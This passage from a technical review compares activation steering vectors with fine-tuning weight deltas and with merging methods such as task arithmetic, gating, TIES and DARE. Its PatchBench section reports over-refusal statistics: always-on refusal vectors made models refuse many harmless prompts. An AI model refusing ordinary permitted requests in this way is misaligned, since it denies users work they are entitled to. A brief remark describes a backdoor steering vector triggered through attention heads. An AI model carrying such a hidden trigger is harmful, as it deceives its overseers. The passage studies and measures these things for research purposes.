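| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The fixed vectors recovered at least 80% of the improvement from full tuning in every row. They matched full tuning in one row and beat it by seven points on MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experimenters attributed that seven-point gain to the regularising effect of training so few parameters. The largest shortfall was 6.6 points, for Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K.

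These figures come from the first version of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, and they support the claim that fixed vectors come close to the accuracy of fully RL-tuned models and sometimes match it. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 makes a stronger claim, that one vector per layer "matches the accuracy of fully RL-tuned reasoning models". According to that abstract, the vectors add about 0.0016% more parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model.

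LoRA scored higher than the fixed vectors in 13 of 16 comparisons, including those in which a model trained on one problem set was tested on the other. It mostly narrowed the remaining gap, from 6.6 points to 1.1 for Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K and from 6.1 to 2.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the experimenters write that it always closes the gap. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from giving each token its own offset, because the LoRA adapters also had many more trainable parameters.

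The overall gains may also overstate how much arithmetic the models learned. A score near zero before training doesn't necessarily mean that the model could not do the arithmetic, because the reward required the answer in a box and a correct answer without one scored zero. A fixed vector is well suited to teaching the habit of boxing answers, since the habit is the same for every problem. The words that the learned vectors promote in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also suggest a general way of working, such as "correctness" and "precision" in a middle layer and "because" and "therefore" near the final layer. The Instruct model, which had the best score before training, is also the one where fixed vectors stayed within two points of full tuning throughout.

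Adding a vector at every layer also differs from adding one offset to the whole model, because the later layers respond to each vector differently on each problem. The experiment shows how much a set of fixed offsets can achieve in combination with those responses, but not how constant the shifts inside a fully tuned model are.

### From a fixed vector to a function of the activation

The edit with which Adila and colleagues nearly matched full fine-tuning is, as noted above, a function of h and not a fixed vector. It replaces h with

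h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ and W₂ are thin learned matrices, of rank 8 in the main comparison, and φ is either a nonlinear function or nothing at all. Without φ, the result is (I + W₂W₁)h, where I is the identity matrix. This is what one gets by attaching a LoRA adapter to a layer that originally passes its input through unchanged.

Their first-order comparison of steering and fine-tuning in a gated feed-forward network, outlined above, also yields a condition for a fixed vector to imitate a weight delta. A small shift Δh in the network's input changes the output by about

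W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ W_gΔh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_uΔh]

where φ is now the network's own nonlinear function and φ′ is its slope. Fine-tuning W_g and W_u puts ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h in place of W_gΔh and W_uΔh. A fixed v can imitate the trained W_g and W_u if ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h barely change from one input to the next and W_g v and W_u v come close to them. If they do change, Δh has to change with them, as Adila and colleagues' adapter allows. The formula holds only for small edits, a limit that they acknowledge.

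They also prove a proposition about what each kind of edit can express. Take a block that computes x + W₂F(x), where x is the stream, F(x) is the nonlinear part's hidden state and W₂ is now the output matrix. Fine-tuning W₂ changes how the block uses F(x) but leaves x as it is. Multiplying the block's output by a matrix changes both terms together. With both edits, the block can compute almost any Ax + BF(x): one multiplies the output by A and sets the output matrix to A⁻¹B, provided that A has an inverse. (The published proof inverts A − I instead, which appears to be a slip.)

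To see the difference with single numbers, let F be the ReLU function. Then x + F(x) equals x for negative inputs and 2x for positive ones, so its slope changes from 1 to 2 at zero.

| Edit | Slope for negative x | Slope for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning the output weight | 1 | Any value |
| Multiplying the block's output by β | β | 2β |
| Both | Any value except 0 | Any value |
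| Adding a fixed number c | 1 | 2 |

The last row isn't part of the proposition, but it follows immediately because a fixed offset raises or lowers the whole line without changing either slope. The proposition also assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change F, but real fine-tuning can change the weights inside it. In practice, the extra expressive power had modest effects. When Adila and colleagues trained weight deltas and activation adapters together, forcing them to write to perpendicular directions, the combination was best or tied for best in five of nine tests.

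Their most relevant comparison, reported in passing, is between a fixed vector trained after every layer and a rank-one adapter trained at the same places. The adapter adds u(a·h), so the two differ only in whether the amount added along u can depend on the input. The table shows how many percentage points each fell short of full fine-tuning, averaged over six tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and nested expressions.

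| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-one adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Letting the amount vary made no real difference on the smallest Llama model and recovered about two thirds of the shortfall on Gemma. Some individual tests showed larger differences than the averages. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Gemma scored 9.1 points below full fine-tuning with the fixed vector and 0.2 points below with the rank-one adapter. On the same test, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher with fixed vectors than with full fine-tuning.

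On ListOps, which asks for the value of a nested list expression, Qwen3 4B fell 11.8 points short with fixed vectors, 13.5 with rank-one adapters and 3.1 with rank-8 adapters. The task seems to have required several directions at once, which a single gate could not provide. Making the adapter nonlinear added little in any of the larger models tested. An adapter that is linear in h can therefore supply most of what a fixed vector lacks, if its rank is high enough.

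### Averaging the effect of a weight change

The average shift that a weight change causes in the activations can also be used for steering, as in *First-Order Steering*. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*. They took one gradient step on BoolQ questions recast as true or false statements and averaged the shift in each layer. They then compared this average with an ordinary contrastive steering vector, the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones.

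The cosine between the two vectors peaked at about 0.58, in layers 19 and 20. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero, so the agreement is real, but only about a third of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The two still had similar effects when used as steering vectors, and the one from the gradient step raised accuracy by up to 10 points. The agreement was strongest at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and disappeared with the larger step at 10⁻³.

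Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko argue that the average shift should have the same effect on the loss as the weight change, to a first approximation. This is true only under a further condition. Let s be the shift that the weight change causes on a given input, and let g be the direction in which the loss on that input falls fastest. The average improvement is then the average of g·s, which splits into two parts:

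E[g·s] = E[g]·E[s] + E[(g − E[g])·(s − E[s])]

Here E is the average over inputs. A fixed vector equal to the average shift provides only the first part. The second part is the benefit of shifting different inputs differently, which averaging removes.

Suppose shifts are one-dimensional, half the inputs need a push of +1 and the other half need −1, and the weight change supplies exactly that. Then E[g·s] is 1, but the averages of g and s are both zero, so the fixed vector gives no improvement. Suppose instead that every input benefits from a push of +1, while the weight change shifts half of them by 2 and the rest by 0. The constant share is 50%, yet the fixed vector, a push of 1 everywhere, gives the same average improvement as the weight change. A fixed vector can therefore work well even when it approximates the weight change poorly, as long as the same push helps most inputs.

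Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's larger experiment shows that a steering vector can improve performance on a task without closely copying a weight change's effect. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they sampled random weight changes, kept those that improved performance, averaged the resulting activation shifts, and steered with the average. In 11 combinations, the steering vector gained more than the best weight change used to make it, partly because they could tune the vector's layer and coefficient. On BoolQ with the smallest model, the vector gained 10.7 points and the best weight change gained 4.7.

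But a random vector of the same length raised the score there by 5.7 points, so some of the gain didn't depend on the vector's direction. They report that their vectors beat such random controls in 9 of the 14 combinations. In their table, their vectors' best gain is higher in all 14, so they presumably used a stricter criterion for the count. The side effects were sometimes severe. A vector that raised OLMo-7B's score on BoolQ by 1.2 points lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 17 points.

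Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the one-step result may not extend to finished fine-tuning. In small LoRA-tuned models that had forgotten a task, the main initial gradient directions captured only about 15% of the weight change that restored the task. The first ten training steps together captured about 77%, because the useful directions kept moving during training. In a tiny four-layer transformer, the activation shifts for different examples lay mostly along two or three directions in the first and last layers, but spread over roughly seven to ten in the two middle layers. A single vector cannot reproduce shifts that vary along several directions, whatever its coefficient.

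### Where a fixed offset is enough

A fixed offset is a good approximation when adding the same vector helps on nearly every input the edit is meant for. An attitude to risk is the clearest case. The habits of step-by-step mathematics, including the answer format, also seem to largely fit this description. The meaning of a codename fits too if the user applies the vector only at the codename.

A fixed offset can produce behaviour that differs between inputs. The backdoor vector worked because the attention heads already distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Fixed vectors also matched full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on Winogrande, where the model chooses between two words to complete a sentence and the correct choice varies from one sentence to the next. This is probably because a large model already works out most of these answers, and the offset only has to make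 the model output them.

A fixed offset falls short when the edit itself has to make the distinction the task requires, as fine-tuning apparently had to for Gemma on BoolQ and for Qwen on nested expressions. Fixed vectors did well on BoolQ in a larger model, so the task alone doesn't determine whether an offset is enough. That depends on what the original model can already compute after the point where the offset is added. Nearly all of these scores come from the task on which the vector or adapter was trained, or from a closely related one, so they are weak evidence of how a fixed offset affects text it was never meant to change.

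## Keeping edits apart by the inputs they respond to

A weight delta that has no effect on another task's inputs cannot interfere with that task, however different the two tasks are. This is the leading explanation of why task arithmetic works when it does. It also looks like the hardest explanation of merging to apply to steering, because a steering vector is the same for every input.

### Weight disentanglement

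Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, called the property weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and let each task t have its own set of inputs Dₜ, with no overlap between the sets. The model is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside all the sets

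On task 1's inputs, the merged model behaves as if it contained only task 1's delta. On inputs that belong to no task, it behaves like the original model. The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a set of useless deltas can satisfy it.

For two tasks, the disentanglement error ξ measures how far a model departs from the first condition:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

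The sum runs over the two tasks, and each average E is over that task's inputs. For a classifier, the distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. If adding the second delta changes the prediction on 10% of task 1's images, and adding the first changes it on 5% of task 2's, then ξ is 0.15. ξ includes changes that correct mistakes, but excludes changes on inputs outside both tasks.

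Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested task arithmetic on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image-classification tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and added all eight deltas with one shared coefficient. The table gives results for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. Normalised accuracy is the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, averaged over the eight tasks.

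| Model | Absolute accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 |

Linearising replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the original weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. In the linearised model, the effects of several deltas add up exactly. The deltas can still interfere, because the second adds J(x)τ₂ to the output on task 1's inputs unless that product is zero. In practice, ξ stayed low over a wider range of coefficients in linearised models than in ordinary ones, where it rose once both coefficients exceeded 1.

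Disentanglement also depends on pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialized ViT-B/32 separately on each task, the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the merged model scored 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%. Deltas are added the same way with or without pretraining, so whether the sum works depends on what the network has already learned.

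### Training deltas to ignore other tasks

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) state the condition for two tasks in a linearised model: J(x)τ₂ must be zero on task 1's inputs, and J(x)τ₁ on task 2's.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, turn this condition into a training penalty. While they train one delta, they penalise the average squared length of its effect on the other tasks' inputs. For a single linear layer, ignoring a factor that weights the output directions, the penalty is

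E‖ΔWa‖² = tr(ΔW A ΔWᵀ), with A = E[aaᵀ]

where a is the layer's input on another task and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix A summarises which input directions the other task uses. Its owners can share A, along with a similar matrix for the output side, without sharing any images.

Merging linearised ViT-B/32 models with the penalty gave 86.0% absolute and 97.8% normalised accuracy, against 78.8% and 89.9% without it. The eight separate models averaged 90.9%. Porrello and colleagues also measured the squared length of J(x)τ. The penalty pushed this value towards zero on other tasks' images. Without it, a delta's own images were much harder to tell apart from the rest by this measure.

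The gain was smaller on language tasks. With six tasks merged in T5-base, a Google text model, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%. A competing method that uses the other tasks' data during training reached 81.3%.

Liu and colleagues' method, OrthoReg, is less direct. It pushes the columns of each weight update towards being perpendicular to one another and of length 1. They argue that this also makes the updates for different tasks nearly perpendicular. With ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32, OrthoReg raised the merged model's absolute accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% and its normalised accuracy from 77.6% to 93.9%.

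Most of the second gain seems to come from the separate models being less accurate with OrthoReg. Dividing absolute by normalised accuracy suggests that they averaged about 91% without it and about 78% with it. These figures are approximate because normalised accuracy is an average of ratios. OrthoReg may reduce interference partly by limiting what each delta learns.

### The input directions of a weight delta

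The singular value decomposition shows which inputs a delta responds to. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The change to the layer's output is then

ΔWh = σ₁(q₁·h)p₁ + σ₂(q₂·h)p₂ + …

Each qₖ is an input direction, each pₖ is an output direction, and σₖ is the strength of the link between them. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The delta has no effect on an input with no component along any of the qₖ. Two deltas can therefore coexist if each has almost no effect on the other's inputs, even when they push the output in opposite directions.

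Suppose there are two inputs, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and an output direction u. The first weight change, u(1, 0), is meant to shift the output for A by +u. The second, −u(0, 1), is meant to shift the output for B by −u. The matching steering vectors are +u and −u.

| Edit | Change on A | Change on B |
|---|---|---|
| First delta | +u | 0 |
| Second delta | 0 | −u |
| Both deltas | +u | −u |
| Vector +u | +u | +u |
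| Vector −u | −u | −u |
| Both vectors | 0 | 0 |

The summed weight deltas produce both intended changes exactly, while the summed steering vectors cancel on every input. A smaller coefficient doesn't help, because any imbalance between the vectors moves A and B the same way.

The inputs don't have to be perpendicular. If B is (0.6, 0.8), the first delta would change B's output by 0.6u. Changing that delta to u(1, −0.75) fixes this, because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with A and 0 with B. The new delta is 25% larger. As A and B become more alike, the delta has to grow without limit, and if they are identical, no delta can change the output for one without changing it for the other.

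Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, uses these input directions to repair deltas after training. For each weight matrix, Xia takes the 16 strongest input directions of every task's delta. He then removes from each delta whatever lies along the directions of the other tasks, and adds up what remains:

ΔW₁ → ΔW₁(I − UUᵀ)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other tasks' directions.

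The method needs no data because a delta's input directions carry information about its training inputs. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a linear layer is a sum of products of an error vector and an input vector, so every row of ΔW is a weighted sum of training inputs. These directions are still an imperfect substitute for the inputs, because a task's inputs may have large components along directions that its delta hardly uses, and the projection doesn't protect those directions. Porrello and colleagues' matrix A includes them because it comes from the inputs themselves.

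Xia measures the overlap between two tasks as the mean squared cosine between their sets of input directions, which is 1 for identical sets. In ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that divides images into smaller patches, the overlap averaged 0.179 across pairs of tasks, about nine times the value for random directions. The projection raised the accuracy of the eight-task merge from 75.2% with task arithmetic to 89.5%. Merging with task singular vectors, which keeps only the strongest singular directions of each delta, reached 87.2% in Xia's reimplementation. The method's original paper reported 89.0% with its own models and setup.

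On the language model RoBERTa-large, the same projection averaged only 31.4 over eight tasks, against 59.7 for task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.2. Scaling explains part of the gap, since Xia's method uses a coefficient of 1, and task arithmetic also falls to 39.8 with that coefficient. The tasks overlapped slightly less than in the image model, so overlap alone doesn't predict damage. Two deltas may use the same input direction because both tasks need the same change there, in which case removing it hurts both. The evidence for separating deltas by input is therefore much stronger for image classifiers than for language models, where most steering takes place.

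### One input direction for every steering vector

In the constant-coordinate form, which appends a 1 to every input, a steering vector v is the weight delta [0 v]. Its singular value decomposition has a single term, with strength ‖v‖, output direction v/‖v‖, and input direction (0, …, 0, 1). Every steering vector at a given site has this input direction, so the overlap between any two of them is exactly 1 by Xia's measure, whatever behaviors they control.

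Xia's remedy fails completely here. If q is the constant direction, projecting one steering vector away from the input direction of another gives

[0 v](I − qqᵀ) = 0

which deletes the vector.

The shared direction also changes what it means for two edits to be perpendicular. For rank-one deltas, the dot product of all their entries splits into two factors:

⟨u₁a₁ᵀ, u₂a₂ᵀ⟩ = (u₁·u₂)(a₁·a₂)

The two deltas in the A and B example are perpendicular because their input directions are perpendicular, even though their output directions are exactly opposite. For steering vectors, the second factor is always 1, so only their output directions can separate them.

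*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.7 to 0.85 between pairs of steering vectors for human values, and corrects for them with the inverse of the overlap matrix. Suppose two vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8. Adding v₁ alone also moves the activation by 0.8 along v₂. The combination 2.78v₁ − 2.22v₂ moves it by 1 along v₁ and by 0 along v₂, but is 1.67 times as long as v₁. The corrected vector is still added to every input alike. The correction is impossible for +u and −u, because the overlap matrix of two opposed vectors has no inverse.

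### Separation in the later layers

Even when edits overlap completely at the site, their effects on the output can depend on the input. Let K(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation at the site. To first order, adding v₂ changes the output by K(x)v₂, while a weight delta in the layer just before the site changes it by K(x)ΔW₂h. The weight delta's effect can vanish on task 1's inputs because ΔW₂h is zero or because K(x) maps it to zero. The steering vector's effect can vanish only in the second way, which can happen on some inputs and not others because K(x) depends on x.

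A small example shows that it can be enough. Let the activation have four coordinates, (a, b, s₁, s₂). On input A, a is 1 and b is 0; on input B, a is 0 and b is 1. Both s₁ and s₂ are 0 without steering. The vector v₁ adds 1 to s₁, and v₂ adds 1 to s₂. A later layer computes

u·ReLU(a + s₁ − 1) − u·ReLU(b + s₂ − 1)

Without steering, the result is zero on both inputs. Adding v₁ alone gives +u on A and 0 on B. Adding v₂ alone gives 0 on A and −u on B. Adding both gives +u on A and −u on B, the same as the summed deltas. Both offsets are present on both inputs, but neither changes the other's effect.

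This works because the later layer already combines each steering coordinate with information about the input. The fixed vector that produced trigger-dependent behaviour seems to have relied on attention in a similar way. Whether a real model can do this for a given pair of vectors has to be tested, as does weight disentanglement. Vectors added late in the model have fewer layers left to separate them.

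The later layers can also make a steering vector's effect depend on the input in unwanted ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines 36 datasets of model behaviours and finds that some examples are "anti-steerable". On these examples, a vector shifts the behaviour in the wrong direction. They were rarer where the activations for the two sides of a behaviour were well separated along the steering direction.

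### The disentanglement error for steering vectors

The definition of ξ carries over if the steered model takes the place of the merged one. Let F(x; s) be the model's output on input x after the user adds s at the site. Then

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(F(x; αₜvₜ), F(x; α₁v₁ + α₂v₂))]

For multiple-choice questions, the distance can again be 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise. For generated text, it is better to measure the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities on a fixed passage, because two samples can differ by chance even when the steering is the same.

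Choosing the inputs is harder because a steering vector for politeness doesn't come with a dataset, as a fine-tuned task does. The measure makes sense if the user wants different behaviours on different prompts, such as formal language for legal questions and humour for stories. If the user wants answers that are both polite and brief, the brevity vector should change the output on the politeness prompts, but this intended change would be included in ξ as an error. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues avoid this case by requiring that the tasks' inputs don't overlap. For behaviours that apply to the same prompts, a better test is whether politeness scores stay the same when the brevity vector is added.

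No published work appears to have measured ξ for steering vectors. The overlap matrix in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering* describes the vectors before any later layer acts on them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also measures side effects only at the steering site, as movement along the directions of other features. Neither shows how many outputs change when a second vector is added to the first. A simple experiment could measure ξ by steering with each vector alone and then with both, on two separate sets of prompts, and plotting ξ against the two coefficients.

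### Gates as input directions

A gate makes a steering vector's effect depend on the input. The user adds g(h)v instead of the same v everywhere, where g is a function of the current activation h. If g(h) = a·h, this is the rank-one adapter that Adila and colleagues compared with fixed vectors, and it is equivalent to a rank-one weight delta with input direction a and output direction v. Two such edits can respond to separate inputs, just as two weight deltas can.

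Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, built gates of this kind into a method called MAT-Steer. It gives every attribute t, such as truthfulness or low toxicity, its own steering vector and its own gate:

h ← h + G₁(h)v₁ + … + Gₙ(h)vₙ, with Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ·h + bₜ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gates act on each token separately, so they can steer one loaded word in a prompt strongly and its neighbours hardly at all.

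In the A and B example, let the gate for +u have w = (6, −6) and the gate for −u have w = (−6, 6), with no bias. On A, the first gate is 0.9975 and the second is 0.0025, so the total change is +0.995u. On B, it is −0.995u. Each input now gets almost the full change intended for it, whereas without gates the two vectors cancelled on every input.

A sigmoid gate most resembles a rank-one delta when it is half open. Near z = 0, σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4, so the edit is roughly a fixed offset plus a rank-one delta. If w·h is −3, however, a linear gate adds −3v and pushes in the wrong direction, while a sigmoid gate without a bias adds only about 0.05v. A sigmoid gate can stay nearly closed over a whole region of inputs, whereas a linear gate is zero only where w·h is zero. With several attributes, the MAT-Steer formula has the same form as Adila and colleagues' nonlinear adapter, except for the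 biases and a final step that restores the activation's original length.

Nguyen and colleagues train the vectors and gates together. The main objective is to make the steered activations from undesirable responses match the distribution of activations from desirable ones. Three penalties accompany it:

- The first penalises open gates on desirable responses, which need no correction.
- The sparsity penalty, on undesirable responses, favours gates that are mostly closed.
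- The orthogonality penalty is the squared cosine between each pair of steering vectors.

As written, the two gate penalties evaluate each gate only on data for its own attribute, so neither directly penalizes the toxicity gate for opening on truthfulness data. That separation has to come from the main objective, which applies all the gates to every attribute's data.

This separation largely emerged. On 100 toxic texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61, and the gates for other attributes averaged 0.14. On 100 neutral texts, the averages were 0.08 and 0.12. The other vectors were therefore still applied to toxic text, at about a seventh of full strength.

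On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on one of toxicity, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on one of social bias. LITO, a competing steering method, reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. Nguyen and colleagues then removed parts of their method and repeated the truthfulness test:

| Version of MAT-Steer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.9 |
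| Without the penalty on desirable responses | 57.4 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 58.1 |
| Without the orthogonality penalty | 59.7 |

Removing either penalty on the gates hurt performance more than letting the vectors overlap. This is expected if input selectivity matters, since two vectors that rarely act on the same token will rarely cancel each other, whatever their directions. But the comparison covers only one test, and none of these versions keeps every gate fully open, so it doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from gating.

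### How well gates spare other inputs

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a refusal vector for a whole prompt only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the fixed vector with λΔh, where λ is a coefficient, Δ is a matrix and h is the activation. It restricts Δ to input directions along which activations from a sample of harmless prompts have almost no component, so Δh is zero or nearly zero for those prompts. Xia applies the same kind of projection to weight deltas, and AlphaSteer can use it only because its edit is a matrix. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that also take images.

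In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with a refusal vector that is always on. For each model, they started with 50 harmful prompts that it had answered without steering. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure, such as an innocent question that contains the same dangerous word. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts not refused.

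| Model | Unsteered | Always on | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

A fixed offset can badly violate the second condition of disentanglement, that an edit should leave other inputs alone. For example, the always-on vector made Gemma refuse more than 70% of the harmless prompts. CAST and AlphaSteer caused many fewer of these refusals in every model, but they also led to fewer refusals of harmful prompts. Some of this trade-off may reflect how Canesse and colleagues tuned each method's strength, since they note that the results are sensitive to such settings.

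AlphaSteer beat CAST on both scores in all four models, but CAST did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 to 3.4 points, AlphaSteer by 2.5 to 10.3, and the always-on vector by 6.2 to 21.6. A likely reason is that AlphaSteer's guarantee covers only prompts whose activations resemble its harmless sample. An exam question may have a component along a direction that the sample hardly used, and Δ can still act on that component.

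All of these tests use a single refusal edit. They measure whether a gate keeps the edit from affecting inputs it shouldn't, which is necessary for two gated edits to coexist on different prompts. They don't test prompts that open two gates at once, where both vectors are added in full and their directions again determine whether they cancel.

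## Sign conflicts and redundant parameters

TIES-Merging and DARE are two of the best-known methods for reducing interference between weight deltas. Both discard many individual entries from the deltas before combining the rest, without taking into account which inputs a delta responds to. Whether either method makes sense for steering vectors depends on what the sign and size of an entry mean, and work from 2026 raises doubts about this even for weight deltas.

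### Trimming and electing signs

Prateek Yadav and colleagues proposed TIES-Merging in 2023. It has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each weight delta, keep the largest entries by absolute value, usually the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each parameter, add up the surviving entries of all the deltas. The sign of the total becomes the elected sign.
3. **Average the entries that agree.** For each parameter, average the nonzero entries that have the elected sign and ignore the rest.

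TIES then multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the original weights. Suppose three deltas have the entries 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6 for some parameter. Their sum is 0.2, so the elected sign is positive. TIES therefore averages only 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0.4, while a plain average of all three would be about 0.07. The elected sign is the one with the larger total magnitude, regardless of how many deltas share it, so −0.6 would outweigh two entries of 0.2.

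With only two deltas, the TIES rule is simpler, as McClendon (2026) explains in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. TIES averages entries that agree in sign, and when the signs conflict, it keeps only the entry that is larger in magnitude.

Trimming is meant to remove redundant parameters, and the other two steps deal with sign conflicts. When two tasks' entries have opposite signs, electing one sign discards the other task's entry. The hope is that each task loses only some of its entries and that the rest are enough for the merged model to perform it.

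Sign election for LoRA adapters should use the product BA rather than the two thin matrices. Reversing every sign in both B and A leaves the product unchanged, so the signs in either matrix alone are meaningless. McClendon applied TIES to the full products.

### Dropping entries at random

Le Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale", later in 2023. It sets each entry of a delta to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

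τ̃ᵢ = mᵢτᵢ / (1 − p)

where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The division keeps the average value of each entry the same. Yu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant, so that one can discard a large share of them at random, and they reported less interference when merging the thinned deltas.

Random dropping can be harmless because each output of a linear layer adds up many products. Suppose a layer has 1,600 inputs, and each contributes the same amount to the change in one output. With p = 0.9, about 160 contributions remain, each ten times as large. Their total is right on average, and its standard deviation relative to the correct value is

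√(p / ((1 − p)n)) = √(0.9 / (0.1 × 1,600)) = 7.5%

where n is the number of inputs. If the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, the relative error is larger.

The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that DARE reduces interference. On average, the thinned deltas have the same sum as the original ones, so if the original sum harms a layer's output, the thinned sum should harm it in nearly the same way.

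### Both remedies on a small decision model

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tested both methods on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers a multiple-choice question in one pass without generating text. They fine-tuned one general model and four specialists from the same released weights. Each specialist trained on the general data plus one extra kind of example: altered option names, requests to a human-resources department, texts with misleading instructions inserted, or texts padded with filler.

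Khan and colleagues used the general model as the starting point, so each delta is a specialist's weights minus the general model's. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the merged model kept. A score of 100% means the merged model was as good as the specialist at that skill, and 0% means it was no better than the general model. The table gives the mean score over the four skills and the change in accuracy on 743 general questions.

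| Merge of the four deltas | Coefficient | Improvement kept (%) | General accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.25 | 52 | +1.7 |
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 75 | +1.1 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 42 | −9.0 |
| TIES, top 20% of entries | 0.5 | 36 | +1.1 |
| TIES, top 20% of entries | 1 | 64 | +1.5 |
| TIES, top 20% of entries | 1.5 | 76 | +1.1 |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 0.25 | 51 | +1.5 |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 1 | 38 | −9.5 |

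The plain sum fails at a coefficient of 1, but halving the coefficient fixes the merge as well as switching to TIES seems to. The plain sum at 0.5 and TIES at 1.5 kept almost the same share of the improvement, had the same effect on general accuracy, and changed the same share of the general model's answers, 13.4%. Khan and colleagues found both settings by looking at the test questions, so both scores are somewhat optimistic. TIES averages the entries that agree instead of adding them, so its result is smaller than the full sum, which may explain much of its advantage at a coefficient of 1.

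They also ran the steps of TIES separately. Trimming without electing signs kept 31% of the improvement, and electing signs without trimming kept 59%. A plain average kept 52%, slightly less than electing signs alone, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The trimmed merge changed only half as many answers as the other, which suggests that it was a smaller edit. No merge came close to a single model trained on all the data, which reached 120% in one run and 116% in another.

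The DARE results bear on sign conflicts as well as redundancy. Dropping 90% of the entries made almost no difference with a coefficient of 0.25, so the deltas were redundant in Yu and colleagues' sense. But dropping them didn't repair the sum that failed with a coefficient of 1.

When each of four deltas keeps a random tenth of its entries, more than one delta survives on only about 5% of the parameters:

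1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

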